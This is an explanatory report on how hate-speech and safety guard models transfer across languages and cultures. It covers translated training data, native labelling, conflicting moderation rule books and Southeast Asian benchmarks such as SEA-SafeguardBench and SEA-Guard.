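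Nozza tested transfer between English, Spanish and Italian with multilingual BERT, separately for hate against women and hate against immigrants. Montariol, Riabi and Seddah (2022) reprint her scores in *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training*. On Italian posts about women, the Spanish-trained model had a macro-F1 of 33.7, compared with an in-domain baseline of 80.8. Detection of hate against immigrants appeared to transfer much better. On Spanish posts about immigrants, the Italian-trained model scored 66.6, above the Spanish-trained baseline of 63.0.

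Some of that contrast came from the datasets, which differed in size. The English training and test sets on immigrants were also so unlike each other that the English in-domain baseline was only 36.8. Montariol and colleagues therefore cut all six datasets to 2,591 posts, made new random splits and averaged five runs. They counted a transfer as failed if it lost more than a quarter of the baseline score. By that rule, four of Nozza's six transfers on hate against women had failed, but none of the transfers on hate against immigrants had. With the new data, all six transfers on women failed, as did two on immigrants.

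Hate against women still transferred worse, losing about 33 points on average compared with 19 for hate against immigrants. Different labelling rules probably don't explain all of this loss. The English and Spanish datasets came from the same shared task (a public competition on common data), yet the English-trained model scored 41.7 on Spanish tweets about women, 35 points below the baseline.

Montariol and colleagues also tried XLM-T, a version of XLM-R further trained on 200 million tweets in more than 30 languages. With XLM-T, the average loss fell to 22 points on women but only to 17 on immigrants. This fits Nozza's explanation, since training on many Spanish tweets gives a model more chance to learn how people use such words. It doesn't prove the explanation, because XLM-T is also much larger than multilingual BERT. Without XLM-T, training on sentiment analysis or recognizing names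 in both languages also improved transfer.

### Fourteen languages and five clusters

The study of 14 languages by Bokaei and colleagues shows how much the choice of source language matters. Many of the 182 scores for models tested on a language they weren't trained on are low. The Chinese-trained model scores 38 on Arabic and the Bengali-trained model 42 on German, where a model that gave every post the same label would score about 33. But the Urdu-trained model scores 85 on Hindi and the Indonesian-trained model 78 on Malay, the same as models trained on Hindi and Malay. The study also reports that the Arabic and Indonesian models beat the Persian-trained model on Persian, but the scores it lists are 80 and 79, compared with 80 for the Persian-trained model.

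Fine-tuning on English sometimes lowered scores in other languages. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct scored 74 on German and 79 on Spanish with prompting alone, while the copies fine-tuned on English scored 69 and 74. They had probably learned patterns specific to the English dataset along with the task.

Looking through the matrix, the researchers picked out five clusters of languages that transfer better to each other than to the rest:

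- Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian
- Urdu, Hindi and Bengali
- Indonesian and Malay
- Korean and Chinese
- French, Spanish, English and German

To explain the pattern, they correlated the transferred scores with three properties of each language pair, using Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Linguistic similarity, calculated from a database of grammatical features and language families, had a correlation of 0.46. The overlap between the years in which the two datasets were collected had a correlation of 0.35, and the difference in their numbers of hateful training examples had one of −0.19. Transfer tends to work better between similar languages, but similarity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings.

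Even that fifth may not be due to language alone. The English, French, German and Spanish datasets come from one collection by the same compilers and cover the same years, so they have more in common than similar grammar. The researchers also correlated raw scores rather than drops from the baseline, so a low score on Korean, where the baseline is 75, is partly due to the difficulty of the Korean test.

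The team then compared four ways of training. The table gives the macro-F1 on each language after training on that language alone, on all the data from the 14 languages, on 2,000 examples from each of the 14, or on the language's own cluster.

| Tested on | Own language | All data | Equal shares | Own cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| French | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Arabic | 91 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
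| German | 90 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| Turkish | 90 | 92 | 91 | no cluster |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Urdu | 85 | 88 | 87 | 90 |
| Indonesian | 82 | 84 | 83 | 85 |
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |
| Chinese | 75 | 72 | 76 | 78 |
| Korean | 75 | 71 | 73 | 75 |

Pooling all the data cut the scores on Persian and Malay by 16 points, even though the pool contained all the examples in those languages. Larger datasets outweighing smaller ones can't fully explain these losses. Bengali had as many training examples as English and still lost 13 points. Persian also lost 13 points in the equal-shares mixture, which kept 2,000 of its 2,060 examples. Conflicting labels may be part of the cause. For example, the Persian dataset's definition of hate covers attacks on people's political beliefs, social class and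 appearance, while the English one refers to people "typically from minority groups".

Training within a cluster raised the scores by about 3 points on average and lowered none. Two smaller models from Google's Gemma family showed the same pattern, with average gains of 2.4 and 2.1 points. But the researchers had chosen the clusters from scores on the same test sets, which favours the clusters, so they also trained on each of the three largest clusters without the language they were testing. The German result is hard to believe, because a model trained on English, French and Spanish scored 93 on German, above the German-trained model, although English alone gave only 69. The paper doesn't explain this 24-point jump, so other researchers should try to reproduce it before an operator relies on it. The corresponding gains for Hindi and Bengali depend on baselines 5 and 9 points lower than those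 in the table.

Bokaei and colleagues suggest that shared culture helps explain why Indonesian transfers so well to Persian, which grammar and language family don't explain. When they read posts that a model classified correctly only after transfer, they found that Arabic data helped with religious and political hate in Persian, and that Indonesian and Malay posts used the same animal insults as Persian ones. A Spanish-trained model recognised open insults against feminists in Chinese but missed an attack on women that alluded to an emperor's downfall. The Korean-trained model did much better on such allusions. Open hate can transfer between distant languages, as when a Persian-trained model recognised a death wish in French that contained a racial insult.

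The researchers rightly present this cultural reading as a hypothesis. They didn't measure cultural similarity, and they chose the examples after seeing the results. The datasets also differ in topics, annotation rules and annotators, and any of these differences could make two datasets resemble each other. Shared vocabulary is another possible explanation. Persian and Urdu have both borrowed heavily from Arabic and use versions of its script, and a comparison of grammatical features would mostly miss this overlap. A proper test would need datasets that differ in culture but share the same language, topics and labelling rules.

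### How guard models do outside English

Early guard models were trained mainly on English. Llama Guard 3 officially supports eight languages, including Hindi and Thai, according to *PL-Guard* (2025), a paper on guard models for Polish. In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested this model and three others, partly on English test sets translated with Google Translate. MD-Judge was one of the best of the four in English, but its F1 score on the Aegis dataset fell from 84.6 in English to 35.3 in translation. Llama Guard 3's score fell only from 68.8 to 63.7.

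The team also grouped the languages by how much text each has on the web. On ToxicChat, the Aegis-Defensive model scored 63.8 in English, 53.7 in Chinese, German and Russian, 45.0 in Arabic, Korean and Indonesian, and 23.1 in Bengali and Swahili. At least part of the decline comes from false alarms, since on the Aegis data the same model flagged many harmless prompts in languages with little web text.

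A test set without harmless prompts can hide this fault. Yang and colleagues treated every prompt in the XSafety dataset as unsafe, and Aegis-Defensive scored higher in other languages (73.1) than in English (67.6). Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) relabeled the prompts in *PolyGuard*, and the same model's F1 was then much lower in other languages (35.5) than in English (66.6).

Developers responded by training guards on more languages, mostly using translated data. The table compares three of these guards with Aegis-Defensive. Each row uses a different test, so results can only be compared within a row.

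| Guard model | Training languages | Test | F1, English | F1, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | English | ToxicChat | 63.8 | 53.7 to 23.1, by amount of web text |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 17 | OpenAI's moderation dataset | 74.4 | 69.5 on average |
| CREST (large) | 13 | Aegis 2.0 | 85.2 | 84.4 (Slovenian) to 78.0 (Icelandic) |
| HaloGuard 1.0 (4B) | 46 | PolyGuardPrompts | 90.3 | 91.6 (European group) to 67.0 (Hindi) |

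About 1.47 million of PolyGuard's 1.91 million training examples are machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, and most of the others come from real conversations with chatbots. On PolyGuardPrompts, a test set that Kumar and colleagues translated from WildGuardMix's test examples, the larger PolyGuard model has an F1 of 87.1 on prompts, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3. It scores 5 to 8 points lower in other languages than in English on three of the four outside benchmarks that compare them. On the fourth, the relabelled XSafety, it scores 37 points lower, and every other tool in the comparison also scored lower outside English.

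CREST is much smaller, with half a billion parameters. Bansal and Mishra trained it on English safety data and on translations into 12 other languages. They chose one or two well-resourced languages from each of their eight language groups. They describe CREST as covering 100 languages and report scores for 11 low-resource ones that it never trained on. Its average over six test sets is between 82.6 and 86.3 in those languages, compared with 86.3 in English. But some of the six, such as StrongReject, contain only harmful requests, so false alarms don't lower the scores on those sets. The gap to English reaches 7 points on the Aegis 2.0 test set, which has both harmful and harmless examples.

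*HaloGuard 1.0* reports that an early version of its model flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The developers had translated only the harmful half of their training data, so the model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. They trained the released version on translations of both harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones.

This worked for most of the languages tested. On PolyGuardPrompts, the larger model wrongly flags 16% of harmless prompts in English, 13% in the European languages, and 18% both in Arabic and in the group of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It wrongly flags 61% in the "Indic" group and 53% in the "Southeast Asian" group. The published averages match a test on PolyGuardPrompts' 17 languages, which include only Hindi from the first of these groups and only Thai from the second, so the two figures are for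 those languages alone. The model also misses 9% of harmful prompts in Hindi and 12% in Thai, compared with less than 3% elsewhere.

*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the problem to the small share of harmful examples in the training data for these groups (29% and 30%). But the share is even smaller for the European group (27%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25%), where the model does well. Scores for another guard on the same Hindi and Thai prompts would help show whether the fault lies in the model or the test. The paper gives no scores for the seven African languages in the training data.

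### Training on translated English data

Translating a labelled English dataset is the standard fix because it is cheap and fast. It preserves the dataset's size, harm categories and balance of harmful and harmless examples. The labels also carry over if the translation keeps the meaning. Kumar and colleagues had three people judge each of 50 examples in each of 16 languages. The majority labels for the English and translated versions had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. However, the same people saw both versions, which may have made them more consistent. Agreement between annotators was only 0.46, so the labels were uncertain even before translation.

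Translation tends to lose tone and slang. HaloGuard's developers found that language models turn slangy requests into polite, formal prose unless told to preserve the style. Models also refuse to translate some harmful texts, typically 5% to 20% per language, and one refusal in Swahili entered the data as a harmless example. In a trial with Amharic, the model meant to check translation quality rejected 29 of 30 translations that the developers judged accurate, so they switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

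A dataset translated from English also lacks whatever English speakers didn't write about. In PolyGuard's training data, the most common harms in the translated part are non-violent crime and hate, while sex crimes and sexual content dominate the real conversations. The two parts come from different kinds of sources, so language explains only some of the difference. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, the developers of LionGuard 2, a classifier for Singapore, found that adding naively translated training data made it worse. Lemofouet and colleagues also describe CultureGuard, whose developers adapted their examples to each culture and checked them with native speakers. On non-English benchmarks, their model beat models trained on translated English data.

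Testing on translated data hides most of these losses. For example, a translator might turn the American insult "trailer trash" into "basura de remolque", a literal Spanish rendering that Spanish speakers wouldn't use. A guard trained on such translations learns to flag the phrase, and is scored as correct for flagging it in a test set from a similar translator. The insults that Spanish speakers do use are missing from both the training data and the test. Copying labels from the original text has a similar effect. If the translator makes a threat sound harmless but the label stays "harmful", the guard learns the wrong label and the test counts it as correct.

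CREST's use of translated tests could explain why it reports much smaller transfer losses than the study by Bokaei and colleagues. In CREST, Bansal and Mishra trained one model on Hindi translations and another on Chinese ones. On six Indic languages, the Chinese-trained model was only 3.6 points worse than the Hindi-trained one. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Hindi-trained model was less than a point behind. Bokaei and colleagues used posts written by native speakers, and transfer between distant languages often lowered scores by 30 to 50 points. The two studies differ in task and metric, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But the contrast suggests that modern multilingual models handle a change of language fairly well when the content and labels stay the same, and that much of the loss on native posts comes from changes in what people write and how annotators label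 it.

CREST's results on other kinds of data are mixed. The larger model scores 81.8 on IndicSafe, which has region-specific labels for Indic languages, but 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a dataset about local norms that wasn't made by translation. WalledGuard, an English-only guard, scores 67.4 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, and Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that CREST's lower score illustrates the limits of translated data.

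### Translating each message before classifying it

An operator can instead translate every incoming message into English and run an English classifier on the translation. Bell and colleagues found in *Translate, then Detect* (2025) that this works better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages, according to Lemofouet and colleagues. The English classifier has usually learned from far more labelled data, and the operator has only one model to update when the policy changes.

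Translation can also prevent the false alarm Nozza found. A translator that reads the whole sentence may turn "puta" into an English intensifier, and the classifier is then unlikely to label the sentence misogynistic. But a literal translation would recreate the false alarm, and an overly polite one would hide real abuse. The classifier receives only the translation, so it can't recover what the translator dropped. Code-mixed text is especially risky to translate. One team in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues developed a translation method that preserves toxicity and demonstrated it on Singlish, the mixed English of Singapore.

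Translating every message before classifying it adds a cost and a delay that translating the training data avoids. Using an outside translation service also exposes private messages to a second system. But the operator can replace a poor translator without retraining the classifier.

Translated test sets make this method look better than it is, too. If the test items were first written in English, translating them back roughly restores the originals, which are exactly the kind of text the classifier was trained on. Measuring how much the translation step loses requires messages written by native speakers.

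### Labelling a few hundred native examples

The third repair is to collect some real posts in the target language and have native speakers label them. These posts contain the slang, targets and taboo words that translations miss, and the labels reflect local judgement. To measure how many posts are needed, Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 10 and 2,000 posts in Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Hindi and Arabic, with ten random samples of each size. They first trained some of the models on 20,000 English examples.

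The first 200 labels brought most of the benefit. A model trained only on Italian rose from a macro-F1 of 40 with 20 labelled posts to 73 with 200, but only to 79 with 2,000. English data partly made up for missing Italian labels. With 20 Italian posts, models trained first on English scored 63 to 66.

For Spanish, after one of the English datasets, the results follow

macro-F1 ≈ 0.554 + 0.036 ln N

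where N is the number of labelled Spanish posts. This gives 0.75 for 200 posts and 0.83 for 2,000. Every doubling adds about 2.5 points, so going from 10 posts to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, at a hundredth of the cost.

Training on more labelled posts from the same dataset can even make a classifier worse on other texts. The team also tested the models on Multilingual HateCheck, which none of them had trained on. The table gives macro-F1 for models trained first on English examples designed to be hard for classifiers. Each cell shows the scores after further training on 20, 200 and 2,000 labelled posts in the target language.

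| Language | Held-out posts from the same dataset | Multilingual HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 66, 75, 82 | 83, 82, 80 |
| Portuguese | 63, 70, 72 | 76, 77, 76 |
| Italian | 63, 73, 77 | 79, 80, 75 |
| Hindi | 52, 56, 60 | 57, 53, 33 |
| Arabic | 52, 66, 70 | 60, 50, 31 |

In Hindi and Arabic, the models improved on their own dataset but came closer to never flagging anything on HateCheck, where a model that flags nothing would score 23. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to how the posts were collected. The Hindi dataset came from trending hashtags about Covid and Indian politics, and the Arabic one from keywords about conflict between Islamic sects. The low share of hate in these datasets probably contributed too. Only 12% of the Hindi posts and 23% of the Arabic ones are hateful, compared with roughly 70% of the HateCheck cases, so a model that has learned to flag rarely will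 miss many hateful cases. The team recommends labelling a small set first, checking what it adds, and then collecting posts in a different way instead of labelling more of the same.

These experiments used small models from 2022, and a current language model might need fewer labels to reach the same scores. Reading hateful posts to label them can also harm annotators. Besides the 200 training examples, the researchers set aside another 1,300 to 2,500 labelled posts per language for tuning and testing. A smaller native test set would still be worth paying for, even for an operator who trains only on translations, because it can reveal losses that a translated test set hides.

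## What counts as harmful differs between rule books and communities

Native speakers who label posts for a new classifier must follow some rule about what is harmful, and another team following a different rule might label the same posts differently. This difference, called concept shift, can occur even between two datasets from the same platform, in the same language and on the same topics. Neither more source data nor a stronger model can resolve the conflict, because the text doesn't show whose rule applies.

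### Definitions that conflict on paper

*Define Your Terms* (2024) compares the definitions behind several datasets. One dataset counts a post as offensive if anyone could take offence at it. Another explicitly excludes offensive language, blasphemy, defamation and the denial of historical events from its definition of hate speech. A post claiming that a famous massacre never happened would be offensive in the first dataset and not hateful in the second. A developer who merged the two labels into one "harmful" class would train on nearly identical posts with opposite labels.

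Definitions also differ on swearing. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, defines neutral text as containing no bad language. "The fucking bus is late again" would therefore probably count as abusive under that definition, although it attacks nobody.

*Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) breaks a definition of hate speech into separate choices, such as which groups it protects, whether an attack on a dominant group counts, and whether it matters who is speaking. "Men are trash" is hateful under a rule that protects every gender, but not under one that protects only disadvantaged groups. Two teams that differ only on this choice could label thousands of posts differently.

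Some rules depend on facts that the text doesn't contain. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (2025) points out that platform policies often consider the author's intent, while detection models typically do little to capture it. Yin and Zubiaga note that definitions of abusive language, unlike those of offensive language, tend to require intent. If a friend and a stranger send somebody the same insult, a policy based on intent could treat the two messages differently, but a classifier that reads only the message has to give both the same score.

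Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared the categories of popular public datasets and found that many teams defined supposedly equivalent concepts differently, which made most of the datasets incompatible. The same researchers then tested how well classifiers transfer between datasets (Fortuna, Soler Company and Wanner, 2021, *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize across datasets?*). Broad categories such as "toxic" and "offensive" were better for training across datasets than "hate speech". This makes sense if teams agree more about what is rude than about which rude posts are also hateful. According to Hong and Gauch (2023), in *Improving Cross-Domain Hate Speech Generalizability with Emotion Knowledge*, the 2021 study attributed poor transfer to the uneven mix of explicit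 and implicit hate as well as to differing definitions.

Hong and Gauch removed prior shift from their experiment by sampling six datasets so that about half of the texts in each were harmful. BERT's F1 still averaged 65 on datasets it hadn't trained on, compared with 87 on the dataset it had trained on. Flagging every text would have scored 67. The remaining loss of 22 points comes from both unfamiliar texts and conflicting labels.

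### The same sentences in seven moderation systems

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared the rules built into commercial products by sending them all the same set of more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Each of the 958,500 hateful sentences combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, and most also called for excluding or harming the group. The rest were positive or neutral. The groups ranged from races and religions to "woke people" and anti-vaxxers. The wording around the group names was the same for every group, so any difference in results between groups came from the name.

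On the hateful sentences, the average score was 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service, 0.797 for the language model Mistral Large, 0.569 for GPT-4o and 0.514 for Perspective API. DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's moderation service scored between Mistral Large and GPT-4o. The systems scored hate against sexual orientations highest, at 0.822 on average, and hate against interest groups lowest, at 0.500. Their scores varied most for groups defined by their interests, education or class, which many hate speech policies don't protect.

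These averages probably overstate how differently the systems would moderate, because their scores don't mean the same thing. Perspective API returns a toxicity score, the moderation services return a confidence value, and the researchers asked the language models for a rating. A score of 0.6 could therefore be a strong warning from one system and a weak one from another. OpenAI's moderation service averaged 0.417 on hate against "woke people" and 0.814 on hate against Christians, while Perspective API averaged 0.508 and 0.588. OpenAI's service may treat hate against Christians as far more serious, or it may simply spread its scores more widely. GPT-4o, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral's service also scored hate against Christians higher than hate against "woke people".

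Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to study each system's own idea of it. The results therefore apply to platforms that accept the default settings. Such platforms may be common. The Annenberg School for Communication quotes Fasching as saying it is "highly likely" that platforms like Facebook, Instagram and X use or are seriously considering these or similar systems. The models might agree more with each other if a platform supplied its own written policy.

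*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, swapped the names of groups in otherwise identical sentences and found that the sentences received higher hate scores when they named most minorities than when they named dominant majorities. The differences were mostly larger in sentences that contained no hate. They were small for some groups and varied between services, with OpenAI's apparently the least biased. A service that scores a harmless sentence higher because it mentions a minority has learned to treat the group's name as a sign of hate, so not every disagreement between vendors reflects a difference in policy.

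### Readers who apply the same rule differently

Two annotators using the same definition can also label the same post differently. For example, some words that outsiders consider slurs can be friendly in African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators of several widely used datasets had rated tweets with features of this dialect as more toxic. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American.

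The team then gave some annotators information about a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race. These annotators were significantly less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. Many of the original labels were therefore probably misreadings that this information would have prevented. But some annotators might have become more lenient because they didn't want to appear racist.

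Countries that share a language also differ in what they count as harmful. For CREHate (2024), Nayeon Lee and colleagues had annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same English posts. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts, and the two that differed most disagreed on 26%. Sarcasm and divisive topics caused most of the disagreement. Language models given no examples tended to match the Western countries' labels better than those of the other countries.

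Random labeling errors could produce the 56% figure even if all five countries had exactly the same values. If each country's label were wrong at random for 11% of posts, the chance that all five were right about a post would be 0.89 to the fifth power, or 56%. Lee and colleagues found statistically significant differences between countries, so random error isn't the whole explanation, but the share of unanimous posts isn't enough to determine how much of the disagreement is cultural.

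### Telling mistakes from disagreement

Whether an unusual label is a mistake depends on what the annotators were supposed to do. *Hate Speech Criteria* distinguishes between prescriptive definitions, where annotators apply the dataset builder's rule, and descriptive ones, where they report their own judgement. A label that breaks a prescriptive rule is an error, but an unusual label under a descriptive definition may be a minority's honest view. For many datasets, it is unclear which kind of definition the annotators were meant to use.

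Collecting more labels per post helps separate real differences between communities from random ones. Suppose 60% of people in country A would call a joke offensive, compared with 40% in country B. If five people in each country vote, the majority labels differ 57% of the time. But two countries where 60% find the joke offensive would also get different labels 43% of the time by chance. With 101 voters in each country, these figures become 96% and 4%. Larger panels don't remove a misreading that most annotators share, which is why the dialect experiment needed to give annotators new information.

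Even a reliable majority label discards the minority's view. In The Stanford Daily's *‘People will always disagree’*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein says the usual test scores suppress minority voices for this reason. If 40% of readers find a joke hateful and the classifier lets it through, the decision is scored as correct. Storing the share of votes preserves the minority's view, but someone still has to decide how large a minority must be to get a post removed.

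### A benchmark written in Southeast Asia

SEA-SafeguardBench, which Tasawong and colleagues published in December 2025, is the most detailed test of local rules for guard models. It contains 13,830 prompts and 7,810 replies in English, Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Its three parts require different amounts of local knowledge.

The general part consists of 600 English prompts with replies, taken from three existing safety datasets. These were machine-translated into the seven other languages. Native speakers then edited the translations and could make an insult ruder if it sounded unnatural.

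For the second part, annotators listed 1,338 topics from their own countries, such as festivals, foods and local figures. They then wrote a safe and a harmful prompt about the same subject, each in English and in their own language. One harmful Thai prompt is a request for a post claiming that sky lanterns don't disturb flights.

The third part is about things people shouldn't do in a particular country. The team used 120 topics to generate requests for content that encourages the behaviour, explains how to do it, or presents it as proper. GPT-4o wrote the replies in English, and translators put the requests and replies into the local language. Four annotators labelled each pair as safe, sensitive or harmful. "Sensitive" was for texts that might upset some people without hurting anyone, such as a letter to the King of Thailand criticising the government. Texts without a clear majority label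 were also classed as sensitive.

The 50 annotators were students at a top university in the region who had passed a trial round. They included 15 Thai speakers but only three Filipino speakers. Their labels are more local than those in a translated dataset, but may not represent the views of farmers, older people or religious minorities.

Some labels would surprise an outsider. One newsletter told people in Myanmar that they may touch monks without permission. Annotators labelled it safe, but Llama Guard 3 flagged it. They labelled a blog post harmful for saying that criticising Buddhism is acceptable, and Llama Guard 3 did not flag it. Both of the classifier's verdicts count as errors, but the second is an error only under a rule that protects religion from criticism.

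The annotators' guidelines required texts to be culturally appropriate for people in the country concerned, but the general language models in the test instead received a list of 14 ordinary categories of harm, such as violent crime, hate and privacy. The benchmark therefore partly measures the difference between the two rule books.

### How large is the cultural loss?

The paper reports tests of 20 models, but its main table lists 24 guard models, general language models and commercial services. On average, AUPRC was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English on the general prompts, and 6.1 and 5.4 points lower on the two cultural parts. The systems had little trouble with local names and festivals when the intent was clear. In English, 23 of the 24 scored above 86 on the prompts that annotators had written about local topics. But on requests about things one shouldn't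 do, scores were lower than on the general prompts by 36.4 points in English and 36.2 points in the Southeast Asian languages. For replies, the drops were 21.0 and 21.2 points.

In these figures, a change of culture appears about six times as damaging as a change of language, but part of that gap may reflect a difference in the share of harmful items, on which AUPRC depends. The share is constant across languages, because that comparison uses the same items with the same labels, but it falls from 58% of the general prompts to 22% of the cultural requests. Of the 3,010 cultural requests, 764 are safe, 1,576 sensitive and 670 harmful. Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive prompts as safe because a chatbot can still answer them carefully.

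The paper also reports scores without the sensitive items. The table gives average English scores for the systems with a full breakdown (22 systems for prompts and 18 for replies). The last column is a rough estimate of what these systems would score on the general texts if the share of harmful items in those texts matched the share shown in that row. The estimate assumes that the scores that the systems give to harmful and harmless texts follow two normal curves of equal width.

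| Texts | Share harmful | AUPRC | General texts at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 58% | 87.3 | 87 |
| Cultural requests, sensitive ones counted as safe | 22% | 50.9 | 63 |
| Cultural requests, sensitive ones removed | 47% | 80.3 | 82 |
| General replies | 42% | 82.1 | 82 |
| Cultural replies, sensitive ones counted as harmful | 39% | 61.1 | 80 |
| Cultural replies, sensitive ones removed | 9% | 43.2 | 46 |

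By this estimate, about 24 of the 36 points lost on prompts come from the smaller share of harmful items, and about 12 from the requests themselves. Without the sensitive requests, the drop is 7 points, of which about 5 come from the different share of harmful items. Changing the language of the remaining, clear-cut requests lowers the average by 9 points, from 80.3 to 71.3, so the change of language lowers scores on these requests more than the change of culture does.

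The result for replies is more reliable. The team counted sensitive replies as harmful, which makes the share of harmful items almost the same as in the general part, so most of the 21-point drop is real. Removing the sensitive replies lowers the score further, from 61.1 to 43.2, but only because few harmful replies remain. General replies would score about 46 if the same small share of them were harmful.

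For both prompts and replies, the systems separate clearly safe from clearly harmful cultural texts nearly as well as they separate general ones. Most of the drop in performance comes from sensitive texts. At their normal settings, the systems flag on average 11% of clearly safe English prompts, but 26% of clearly safe and sensitive prompts combined, which means they flag about a third of the sensitive ones.

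Tasawong and colleagues think the scores without sensitive texts have limited significance, because handling such texts is the central difficulty of cultural safety. They are right that operators can't ignore these texts, but a score that includes them depends heavily on the arbitrary choice of whether to count them as harmful. If the team had counted sensitive prompts as harmful, as it did with replies, 75% of the cultural prompts would be harmful and even random scores would give an AUPRC of about 75.

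The results for individual countries are even less reliable. Only eight of the 215 English requests about Myanmar are harmful. Llama Guard 3 scores 10.9 on the Myanmar requests when the sensitive ones are counted as safe and 77.9 when they are excluded. For Thailand, which has 76 harmful requests, the two scores are 80.1 and 92.7. The low score for Myanmar is therefore weak evidence that the model is worse at detecting harm in Burmese cultural contexts than in Thai ones.

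### Putting the policy in the prompt

If the correct label depends on the rule book, a developer can give it to the classifier as input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads the operator's rule book along with each text. An ordinary classifier learns P(y | x), the probability of label y for text x, which mixes the rule books behind its training labels. A classifier that also reads the rule book k estimates P(y | x, k), which can stay the same when the classifier moves to a platform with a different rule book. The football forum and the school from the beginning of the report could then use one model with two rule books. *Define Your Terms* applies a similar idea by giving smaller classifiers the definition of each label.

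The operator can only supply rules that somebody has written down. A policy against "disrespect for religion" doesn't specify whether touching a monk is disrespectful, and four annotators with the same guideline often couldn't agree on such cases. Models also don't always apply a policy well. In the study of companion chatbots, gpt-oss-safeguard was given a written policy but did much worse than a guard fine-tuned on labels for the same categories. The operator still needs to test the policy on labelled local examples, though far fewer than training would require. For legal rules, Lemofouet and colleagues describe ML-Bench, a benchmark in 14 languages based on regional regulations.

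### Telling the model to consider local norms

A shorter instruction names the country and leaves the model to infer the norms. Tasawong and colleagues tested this instruction with three general language models on the requests and replies about things one shouldn't do. The table gives the change in AUPRC.

| Texts | SEA-LION v4 (27B) | Llama 3.3 (70B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, English | +3.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
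| Prompts, local languages | +7.3 | −2.7 | −1.5 |
| Replies, English | +2.3 | +0.2 | +2.8 |
| Replies, local languages | +3.2 | +0.9 | +0.6 |

SEA-LION is a version of Google's Gemma 3 with extra training on Southeast Asian texts. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the instruction works only if the model has already learned about the culture. Without the instruction, SEA-LION scored 64.7 on prompts in the local languages and the ordinary Gemma 3 scored 65.3, so the regional training alone did not help on this test. SEA-LION may have learned the norms but not applied them when given only the general list of harms.

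One model is weak evidence for this explanation. A better test would give the same instruction to the ordinary Gemma 3, which differs from SEA-LION mainly in the regional training. The researchers also told each model which culture to consider. A deployed guardrail would often lack this information, because a message in English could come from any of these countries.

### Training on local data

In *SEA-Guard* (February 2026), Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues tried to build local knowledge into the guard model itself. They had too few native annotators to write a large training set, so they used language models to generate one. For each example, the system specified a country, topic, type of request and intended label, and gave the writing model a persona from that country with a set age and sex. These details matter because neighbouring countries may follow different customs. For instance,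 people bathe Buddha images at the beginning of the Songkran new year festival in Myanmar, but at the end in Thailand.

A language model labelled each text by scoring it ten times on a five-step scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). An average below 0.33 made the text "safe", one above 0.66 made it "harmful", and anything else made it "sensitive". For example, four scores of 1 and six of 0.5 average 0.7, so the text is labelled harmful. The repeated scores are meant to show when the model is unsure, since a single score tends to be overconfident.

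The team also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label with confidence. Synthetic safe prompts are often questions and harmful ones are often commands, so a guard could learn the sentence form instead of the norm. Filtering left 870,000 examples per language. Native speakers checked 100 examples each and found that about 92% had correct labels. Most of the mislabeled examples were in Burmese.

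The table compares the largest SEA-Guard model with other systems on requests about things people shouldn't do and on the replies to those requests. Sensitive requests again count as safe, which keeps all the prompt scores low.

| Model | Prompts, English | Prompts, local languages | Replies, English | Replies, local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 46.0 | 32.4 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
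| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 54.2 | 47.6 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| SEA-Guard (12B) | 59.7 | 61.7 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 3 (27B), no safety fine-tuning | 65.8 | 65.3 | 68.9 | 63.9 |

SEA-Guard improves most on prompts in the local languages, where it beats Qwen3Guard by 14 points. On replies, its advantage is only 1 to 2 points. The comparison also favours SEA-Guard, because the same team wrote the benchmark and designed the model's training data, and both use the same three labels and similar topics. On prompts, SEA-Guard still scores lower than Gemma 3, which is about twice its size and has no special training in moderation. Local training therefore seems most useful to an operator who needs a small, fast guard.

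After its local training, SEA-Guard still performed about as well as Qwen3Guard on general safety tests. It scored 95.9 to Qwen3Guard's 94.8 on the benchmark's general English prompts, and 90.8 to 92.0 on the replies. But in preliminary experiments, adding general safety data to the training mix made the model worse on cultural content. An operator who wants good performance on both kinds of content may have to find the right mix by trial and error, or run two guards.

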